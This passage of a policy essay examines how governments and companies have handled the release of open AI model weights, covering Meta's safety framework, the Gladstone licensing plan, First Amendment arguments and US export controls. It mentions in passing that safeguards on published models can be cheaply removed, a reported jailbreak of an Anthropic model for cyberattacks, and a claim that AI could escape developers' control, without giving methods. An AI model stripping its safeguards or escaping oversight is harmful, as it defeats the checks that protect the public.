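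*Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, did not propose a ban on releasing model weights either. One of its co-authors, Elizabeth Seger, had led the 2023 paper arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The summit paper instead called for governments and companies to report on their progress since Bletchley and to plan future summits. It considered company commitments to safety policies with capability thresholds especially promising, and what the companies agreed at Seoul was close to this.

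### Meta's framework and its revision

Meta has had to apply the Seoul promise to open release more directly than most signatories. In February 2025 it published its first framework, which cited the commitments and restated its intention to keep releasing models openly (Meta, 2025). The framework had three levels of risk. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not mitigate the risk. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant help towards such a scenario, and Meta would not release it. Meta could release a model of "moderate" risk.

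The comparisons in these definitions favoured open release. A model counted as uniquely enabling an attack only if the attack would not occur without that particular model, so a similar model from a rival could keep Meta's out of the critical category. Studies of how much help a model gave compared its users with people who had existing AI models, so each new release could raise the baseline for the next.

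Meta changed much of this in April 2026 with version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model is now high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. The framework now covers catastrophes that people could not cause without general-purpose AI, so existing models are no longer the baseline for deciding which outcomes count. They are still the baseline in studies of how much help a model gives.

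The prescribed responses became milder. According to the framework's change log, the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical ones from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) still called the new version "more rigorous", which is fair as a description of the definitions, since they cover more models. The change in responses is also smaller than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 version staff were already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which they could presumably have released it. The standard for sufficient mitigation now matters more than the risk level a model reaches.

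Version 2 sets a demanding test, in principle, for open-weight releases. Meta's testers must assume an adversary who can retrain the model, and must train it in the dangerous subject themselves to estimate the most it could do. The 2025 version did not spell this out, and some of the mitigations it listed, such as misuse filters and blocking users by location, do not work on a downloaded copy.

The framework's illustrative pass mark for biology is harder to reconcile with open release. It applies to models above moderate risk and uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must respond safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under standard attacks. A model that only just passed would respond unsafely to 60 percent of attacks. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twice would have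 an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4²). A hosted service might notice the repeated attempts, but nobody would be monitoring a private copy. However, Meta reserves the right to require more where the form of release increases the risk.

Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) credits "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" with making the risk acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. Because that judgment rests partly on safeguards around the model, it does not extend to releasing the weights.

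Meta resumed open releases on October 15, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the release thresholds of Meta's framework, which had been renamed again. Meta published detailed results with the model but promised the full evaluation report for later, so outsiders could examine the full evidence only after the release was irreversible.

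ICFG's rule might have forbidden the release of Muse Spark Open. The model uses 42 billion weights for each token, so by the rule of thumb its training would have reached 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens, somewhat more tokens than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Meta's framework also has a compute threshold, but it is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Crossing it makes a model subject to the framework but does not by itself bar the model's release.

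Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not publishing the company's most advanced technology. Withholding its best model also protects a product Meta can sell, so it is hard to tell whether the safety thresholds have changed any of its decisions.

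OpenAI, another signatory, did test what an adversary could do by retraining an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and checked whether it reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's own framework. They did this for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, two of the three categories that the framework tracks. The Seoul commitments imply this kind of test for open models but do not explicitly require it. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. CFG found large differences in safety practices between developers and no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release a model openly.

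### Do self-set thresholds bind anyone?

The most obvious objection to the commitments is that they are voluntary. Companies set the thresholds, judge their own models and face no penalty for breaking the commitments. They may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. Experience before Seoul gave little reason for confidence. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. By late April 2024, three had yet to give the UK's safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government told the magazine that the agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

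The commitments allowed for some outside influence. Companies were supposed to consult trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements those governments had joined. The shared thresholds that ministers planned would have given outsiders a standard for judging a company's own. But the focus of the summits was already shifting. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that French officials had told the center that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 set no common thresholds, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 set none either.

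Before Seoul, Garfinkel and colleagues had argued for letting companies set their own policies. They expected companies to improve these policies from one summit to the next. Organisers would raise the most pressing questions, and independent experts would perhaps comment on the results. The argument has some merit, because in 2024 nobody knew how to write a good capability threshold, and a law would have locked in an early guess. Meta's revision partly supports it. The company corrected real weaknesses in its definitions, and because it published both versions with a change log, anyone can see what it relaxed. However, the plan depended on summits continuing to press companies on safety.

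Voluntary commitments can also attract companies whose governments stay out. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul, although China did not sign the ministers' statement. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American company Magic. That brought the number of signatories to 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have published some of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, were not among them.

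Meta has since moved the final decision on releases up to its board. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that the board would decide whether new models met safety criteria it had approved, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. This puts a check on Meta's executives, but the company is still assessing its own models. Meta has been less willing to accept standards written by others, and declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, was meant to put the AI Act's legal duties into practice.

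## The Gladstone action plan and the free speech objection

Three months before the Seoul summit, the US State Department received a plan that went further than ICFG's and raised the possibility of prison for publishing the weights of a powerful model. It came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) argued that advanced AI could enable attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction or escape its developers' control, and called for Congress to create an agency to license it.

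The State Department commissioned the plan but did not endorse it. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the $250,000 contract was meant to help the department's nonproliferation bureau decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, delivered the plan on February 26, 2024, and made it public on March 11. Gladstone wrote on the first page that the plan's views are not those of the department or the US government. In June the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult.

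### A licensing agency and a margin of time

Under the plan, the executive branch would first impose interim safeguards and tighter controls on the export of AI chips. Congress would then create the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licences, and the United States would finally try to extend the system by treaty. Developers would need the agency's permission to train or deploy a model above one compute threshold, and training above a second, higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise the higher threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. ICFG's proposal also had a movable threshold but did not specify who would move it.

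Harris and colleagues measure the safety margin in time. Their "breakout timeline" is how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. As an example, they sketch rules meant to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. In its simplest form the calculation is a division,

T = C / R,

where C is the compute needed for training and R is the number of operations per second that the actor's chips can sustain. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. To need that long, an actor must have no more than about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly what a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at 40 percent of their rated speed. Twice as many chips would halve the time, which is why the plan relies so heavily on controlling hardware. Better algorithms also shorten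 it, by lowering C, and the authors concede that this could eventually make control through hardware impractical.

Published weights make the calculation irrelevant, because someone who has them does not need to train a model. The only delay is the download, which takes a little over three hours for the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights on a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model also takes far fewer processors than training it did.

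No limit on chips can therefore preserve an 18-month margin over a model whose weights are public. A margin might survive for closed models that are ahead of the best open one, but that lead can be short. DeepSeek estimates the lead over V4-Pro in reasoning at three to six months. A group trying to catch up could also start from the open model's weights.

### Outlawing publication

The full Gladstone action plan, which TIME obtained before its release, recommends that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful AI models' weights, for example under open-source licences. Under the plan, violations could be punishable by jail time.

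Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, went through the full text and described how the rules might fit together. Models fall into four tiers, with tier 2 starting at 10^23 FLOP, tier 3 at 10^24 and tier 4 at 10^25. Tier 4 models would be too dangerous for anyone to develop yet. The plan describes a leak of tier 3 weights as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz infers that developers could publish weights in tier 1 but not in tier 3, with the cutoff somewhere in tier 2.

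On that reading, the limit for open release would be at least ten times lower than ICFG's. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would all be in tier 3, and most of the 84 large open models that Cottier and colleagues counted in June 2024 would be in tier 2. A model could also enter tier 3 by scoring 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Mixtral 8x7b, already public by then, scored 70.6 percent in Mistral's own tests.

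Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied to Mowshowitz that all these numbers were examples, meant only to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds. He said the field was moving too fast for fixed ones. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, and thought they should be figures the authors would actually choose. He preferred to start restricting weights at 10^25 FLOP or, more realistically, 10^26, and to set the threshold for forbidding training no lower than 10^27.

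Besides prison sentences, the plan proposed a civil duty of care that would require developers to safeguard the weights of advanced models and prevent unauthorised use, among other things. Mowshowitz points out that nobody can do either after publishing the weights, so the duty would effectively ban open release even without a criminal offence. A developer could avoid strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, by voluntarily placing its model in tier 3 and accepting that tier's obligations. Sufficiently brazen or damaging violations, apparently including defiance of an order to stop, would be felonies. In an emergency, the government could suspend licences or even impose a general moratorium, and companies could later sue for their losses if the action proved unjustified.

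Edouard Harris and his co-authors knew that the proposal to restrict weights would be unpopular. Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that they had spent a long time looking for alternatives. They were persuaded because anyone with the weights could cheaply remove a model's safeguards. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Harris presented the controls as a way to let open releases continue safely, once developers knew how dangerous an outsider could make a model. He said nobody knew how to find this out at the time. OpenAI tried to find this out a year later through its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b.

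Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies sympathised with the worry about open models but asked whether a ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe. He thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. The government did not adopt it, but bills in 2026 revived the idea of a licence and would require approval before release. Gladstone AI later published a guide for Congress that recommended open hearings on licensing and liability.

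### Weights and the First Amendment

William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, called the plan "Farenheight 451 but for model weights", a reference to Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning, DailyAI reported. Critics argue that a ban on publishing weights would violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment constrains the government's ability to limit both the publication and the use of open models. Because the objection applies only to American law, it would not have stopped most of the governments at Seoul from adopting ICFG's ban, but it could have stopped the United States from enforcing one.

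*LLMs and SCOTUS*, a short blog essay, takes the argument furthest. It argues that a language model's output is words and words are speech, so nearly all regulation of AI is unconstitutional, but it predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A reader replied that, at best, only the output is speech, while most rules for AI target conduct. That distinction applies to a ban on releasing weights, which restricts no particular output. People could still ask the same model any question through a hosted service and publish the answer. To defeat such a ban on free speech grounds, opponents would have to show that the weights themselves are speech, or that people need them in order to speak.

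### The encryption cases

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required permission to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as export. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces how the courts responded. The cases depend on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs after software translates the source code.

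Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the paper explaining it, and he sued. The district court held that both were speech. It reasoned that source code expresses ideas as mathematical or musical notation does, and suggested that even object code was a protected language.

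The government appealed, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds that did not cover object code. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but the panel answered that source code is also written for people to analyse and understand, and that having a practical function does not remove its protection as speech. The panel also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few procedural safeguards.

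The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the court ruled again, the dispute ended when the government allowed Bernstein to post the paper and the code. The decision that technologists remember as establishing that "code is speech" therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force, but only in the states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. But it held that when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting code, they should consider what the code can do. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the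 restrictions.

A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech under the First Amendment but still upheld an order against distributing it.

### Code that people read or a device that runs

Rozenshtein argues that weights should be treated like object code. Nobody uses a list of billions of numbers to explain an idea to a colleague, and even an expert cannot tell what a model does by reading its weights. They mainly serve to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein would still protect a model's source code and the papers describing it as speech.

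Researchers learn from weights, which is one of the main benefits of open release. Rozenshtein argues that this does not make weights speech, drawing on the legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand them one, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect every object and act from which people can learn.

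Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If people could not use a model without its weights, a ban might violate their rights as users, just as a ban on selling a video game would. Most people use models through hosted services, though, which limits this exception. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more expression than necessary.

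*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that weights are data, not instructions, and that a language model's data represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers also choose which texts to include and how much each one counts. The Supreme Court had just held, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and the difference would reflect the developers' choices.

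Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the raw data of a digital photograph either, and both can carry protected speech. Speech also does not need a definite meaning, since the First Amendment protects music without words.

The comparison with a photograph is weaker than it looks. Decoding an image file returns a picture that someone took and chose to share, whereas a model produces answers that nobody wrote, to questions its developers never saw. Paradis acknowledges that language models transform their material far more than ordinary compression does, but sees no basis in existing law for treating that difference as decisive. Another difficulty for the free speech objection is that a developer forbidden to publish weights can still offer the model as a hosted service, so any point of view expressed in its training data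 still reaches the public.

Paradis's argument also covers only language models. Paradis assumes that systems trained on other data, such as protein structures, get whatever protection scientific data get. Even if courts fully accepted the argument, it would not give special protection to a specialised biology model like ESM3, one of the kinds of model that most worry biosecurity experts.

### How closely a court would look

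The label determines how much the government has to prove to defend a ban. If publishing weights were ordinary commercial conduct, a ban would need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, a test that almost any law passes. If it were partly expressive conduct, courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. The government would then have to show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a restriction no greater than that interest requires. If weights were pure speech, as Paradis contends, a ban would face strict scrutiny and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws usually fail that test, though Paradis notes that some national security laws have survived it.

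Preventing biological attacks would count as a compelling interest under any of these tests, so the dispute would be over how well a ban serves that interest. A ban based on training compute applies regardless of a model's output, which supports the claim that it is unrelated to expression. But compute is a poor measure of danger. ICFG's limit, for example, would have blocked the release of Llama 3.1 405B but not the comparably strong DeepSeek-V3. A court might accept that mismatch under intermediate scrutiny, but probably not under strict scrutiny.

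A capability threshold fits better because it restricts only models that tests show to be dangerous. But some of those tests measure what a model can tell people, such as how to grow a pathogen. Opponents could argue that a rule based on these tests singles out weights for the information they convey, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that do that. A test of whether a model can break into computers by itself would be easier to defend because it measures an action.

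The middle level seems most likely for language models. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, judges can consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and weights express much less to a human reader than source code does. But this is a prediction, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described the question as unsettled in October 2026.

### Prior restraint and the design of a licence

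Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The episode suggests that a court may allow a restraint when the feared harm is grave enough, and that the restraint is useless once someone else has published similar material.

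A law that makes it a crime to publish any weights above a threshold punishes people after publication, so it is not a prior restraint in the usual legal sense. A licensing system is one if weights are speech, even though it would allow the release of safe models. Supporters of licensing can reply that the doctrine's preference for later punishment makes little sense here, because a fine or a prison sentence cannot undo the release of weights.

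Because it is unclear whether weights are speech, Vagle proposes that any regime that licenses them include First Amendment protections regardless. Such a licensing law would have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech, and it would protect developers from arbitrary refusals even if the court decided that they are not. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study of licensing and of secrecy rules for AI research, likewise concludes that some First Amendment protection for models would not rule out regulating them.

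The Supreme Court set out the basic protections for a licensing system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film and must prove that the law does not protect it.
- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and can hold it back in the meantime only to preserve the existing situation.
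- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other rulings also require licensing laws to give officials clear standards, so that they cannot refuse permission to people they dislike. For AI, this would mean published criteria for dangerous capabilities, a deadline for the regulator's tests, and a judge who could quickly overrule a refusal.

Gladstone's plan would need substantial changes to meet these requirements. Edouard Harris defended giving the agency fairly broad flexibility to set its own rules, because the technology changes so fast, but broad discretion was one of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules. The emergency powers would let the government halt work first and leave companies to seek compensation later. According to TIME, the plan also suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient,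 although it conceded that this might prove unfeasible. This idea doesn't involve weights, but it is the most vulnerable in the plan because everyone, including Rozenshtein, accepts that research papers are speech.

The *Freedman* protections also carry a greater risk for AI models than for films. A censorship board that missed its deadline had to let a cinema show the film, but the state could still prosecute the owner afterwards. If a regulator missed its deadline for a model, it would have to allow a release that nobody could reverse. A short deadline is therefore safe only if the government has enough skilled testers to find a dangerous capability and document it well enough to persuade a judge in time.

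## Why US reviews and export rules left published weights free

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited public comment on AI models with widely available weights on February 26, 2024, the day Gladstone AI delivered its plan to the State Department. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to study these models and recommend a policy. NTIA received 332 comments and issued its report (NTIA, 2024) on July 30, ten weeks after the Seoul summit.

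### A decision to monitor

NTIA advised the government not to restrict the release of weights for now. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Models were changing too fast for anyone to infer the next generation's dangers from those of the current one.

The drawbacks of restriction were easier to identify. Restriction would make advanced models less transparent and slow research into safety and bias. If developers moved abroad, the United States and its allies would also have less say over who received the weights. A badly drawn rule could miss harms that were already happening. People were making child sexual abuse images with open models of far fewer than 10 billion weights, too small for the review to cover. NTIA accepted that restrictions on a narrow class of models would have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

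NTIA instead proposed a monitoring programme. The government would collect evidence by supporting research and, where appropriate, compelling developers to disclose information or undergo audits. It would then compare risk indicators with preset thresholds and could restrict access to models if warranted. NTIA left the thresholds to later work and conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. An NTIA fact sheet (2024) presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models' key components widely available, which was more favourable to openness than calling the evidence inconclusive.

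### The test of marginal risk

NTIA counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing a model's weights adds compared with similar closed models, other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and models that anyone can already download.

The added risk of an open model depends on what it is compared with. An open language model plausibly poses more risk than a closed one of helping an amateur make a biological weapon, because the amateur can remove its refusals and no company monitors its use. But in 2024 NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than material already on the internet. Comparing models with the internet therefore gave no reason to restrict them on this ground. NTIA added that information might not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

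That result could change with a single better model. NTIA thought that models might pose a real risk if they were trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, or were much better at multi-step reasoning. The comparison with search engines was already a poor fit for biological design tools, which can produce designs that nobody has published. The effect on cyberattacks was unclear even in 2024. Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, which automates break-ins, and might not switch, but NTIA thought that open models could soon help them write convincing phishing messages. These judgments all concerned mid-2024 models, and researchers have since tested much stronger ones.

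Comparing new models with existing open ones lets the accepted level of risk gradually rise, as it could under Meta's first framework. NTIA tried to guard against this by warning that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe system just because equally unsafe ones exist.

### The danger of waiting for proof

Supporters of a ban reply that proof of danger may come too late, and NTIA conceded much of this. Most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

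A simple inequality shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a developer can hold a model back for m months while testers find out whether it is dangerous. Each month of delay costs the public B in lost benefits. The chance that the model is dangerous is p, and releasing a dangerous model does harm H. Waiting is better if

p × H > m × B.

Because nobody can undo a release, H includes all the harm the model will ever do, while the losses from waiting end when the tests do. This argument strongly supports testing before release. It supports an open-ended ban less well, since m then has no limit and people may learn nothing from the delay. It also doesn't provide values for p and H, which NTIA lacked.

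NTIA proposed watching the leading closed models for early warning of dangerous abilities, because open models tend to gain similar abilities within months or years. It also wanted the government to measure that delay, which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, now does. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in, comparable to an American model about six months older.

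A government would therefore have about six to eight months to act on a warning. That is very little time for Congress to pass a law, so the plan depends on legal powers already being in place. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, and CAISI's measurements provide only part of the programme NTIA proposed.

### What counts as an export

NTIA included export controls among the possible restrictions on weights. They looked like the quickest option because the Commerce Department already runs a licensing system. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its classification number and destination.

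Under US export regulations, sending a controlled file abroad counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count too, and lawyers call this a deemed export. The regulations also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

US export rules do not cover most published material. Technology and software are excluded once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution, and posting them on an open website is enough. A licence requirement cannot stop a foreign army from reading material that is already public, and requiring permission before publication would burden research and invite First Amendment challenges. Weights that anyone may download and share fit the exclusion easily, which is the main reason US export law has never stopped an open release.

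The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption source code that uses non-standard methods is exempt from the regulations only after its publisher tells the government where to find it. Since 2020, the regulations have also covered certain files for making guns, even after they are posted online, if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly. The gun files are the closer precedent for weights because, like weights in Rozenshtein's description, they make a machine do something and nobody reads them for their ideas.

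To stop an open release, BIS would need to put the weights in a controlled class, add a similar exception so that they stayed controlled after publication, and treat posting them online as an export. BIS writes the regulations that exclude published material, so it might be able to do this without a new statute. The free speech objection would then be hard to answer, because BIS would be requiring people to get permission to publish code, as it did in the encryption cases.

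Such a rule would also affect Americans' access to the weights, because a public website serves Americans and foreigners alike. A developer could comply only by checking who was downloading the model or by not publishing it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that identity checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about foreign risks or domestic misuse. The point about domestic misuse is hard to answer, because an export rule would still let a developer give the weights to an American who meant harm.

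### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration restricted the export of some model weights, but only those that developers had not published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025. It tightened controls on AI chips and created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the classification covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold BIS considered a reasonable proxy for performance. Exporting such weights to anyone in any country would require a licence unless an exception applied.

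The rule was largely meant to prevent theft. BIS reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model because its architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Each copy stored abroad, even in an allied country, gives thieves another target. But BIS also wanted American companies to be able to serve foreign customers from data centres abroad, so it planned to base permission on the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

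The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. BIS judged that, for the moment, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the global spread of weights after publication. The policy database AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the compute threshold as adjustable, and the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. A strong open release would therefore have lifted controls on weaker closed models. This exemption applies the marginal risk test, since restricting a closed model does little good when a better one is free to download.

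Critics find it paradoxical that a company might need a licence to keep a model's weights in a guarded data centre in a friendly country, but could publish the same weights for anyone to use, including the Chinese army, without permission.

Removing the exemption in January 2025 would not have let BIS block any open model, because none was near the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B had used 38 percent of that amount, and the much later Kimi K3 would probably be at only about a fifth of it.

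The critics have a better case on principle. Controlling copies of published weights is futile because they are so hard to contain, but that is no reason to exempt the developer's first upload, which is the only point at which a control could work. BIS's judgment about benefits and risks does give a reason for the exemption, but only as long as that judgment holds.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no company had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

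In July the new administration's AI Action Plan went further and promoted open models. It said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". It described the decision whether to release a model openly as "fundamentally up to the developer". Under the plan, NTIA, which had studied restrictions a year earlier, would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

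The reasons for not restricting weights had changed. NTIA had called the evidence inconclusive and wanted to keep the option of restrictions open, whereas the Action Plan treated American open models as an asset in a contest with China. New evidence of danger might outweigh the second argument but would not refute it, because that argument does not depend on whether the models are dangerous.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

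Less than a year later, the same administration used export law against two closed models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, available only to selected users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Reddie reports that officials then heard, through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that a researcher at the company had found a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks.

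Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's letter to 5:21 p.m. that Friday. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rules because it worried about the effect on American business.

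Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it was difficult to check users' nationality. An address or a payment card does not prove citizenship. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, and the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such automatic connections could count as exports too. If Anthropic had blocked only some users, it would have been liable for every foreign user it missed.

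Anthropic complied but objected. The jailbreak demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It still supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

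The department first eased its restrictions on June 26, when a second letter let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in return for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the intervening weeks were spent working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

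### A contested reading of the law

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about those services, but found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

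The bigger novelty was treating access as an export. Anthropic kept control of its weights, and foreign customers received only answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The suit was still pending when the controls ended, within days of Mayer Brown's analysis.

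Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, warned that a series of such decisions could become a rule that nobody had debated in public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

So the department stretched export law to cover a closed model whose weights had not left the country, while an open model's weights could be exported anywhere without a licence. A court may reject that reading of the law, but the practical difference between closed and open models will remain. A letter to Anthropic worked within hours because Anthropic ran the servers, whereas published weights can run on machines their developer doesn't control.

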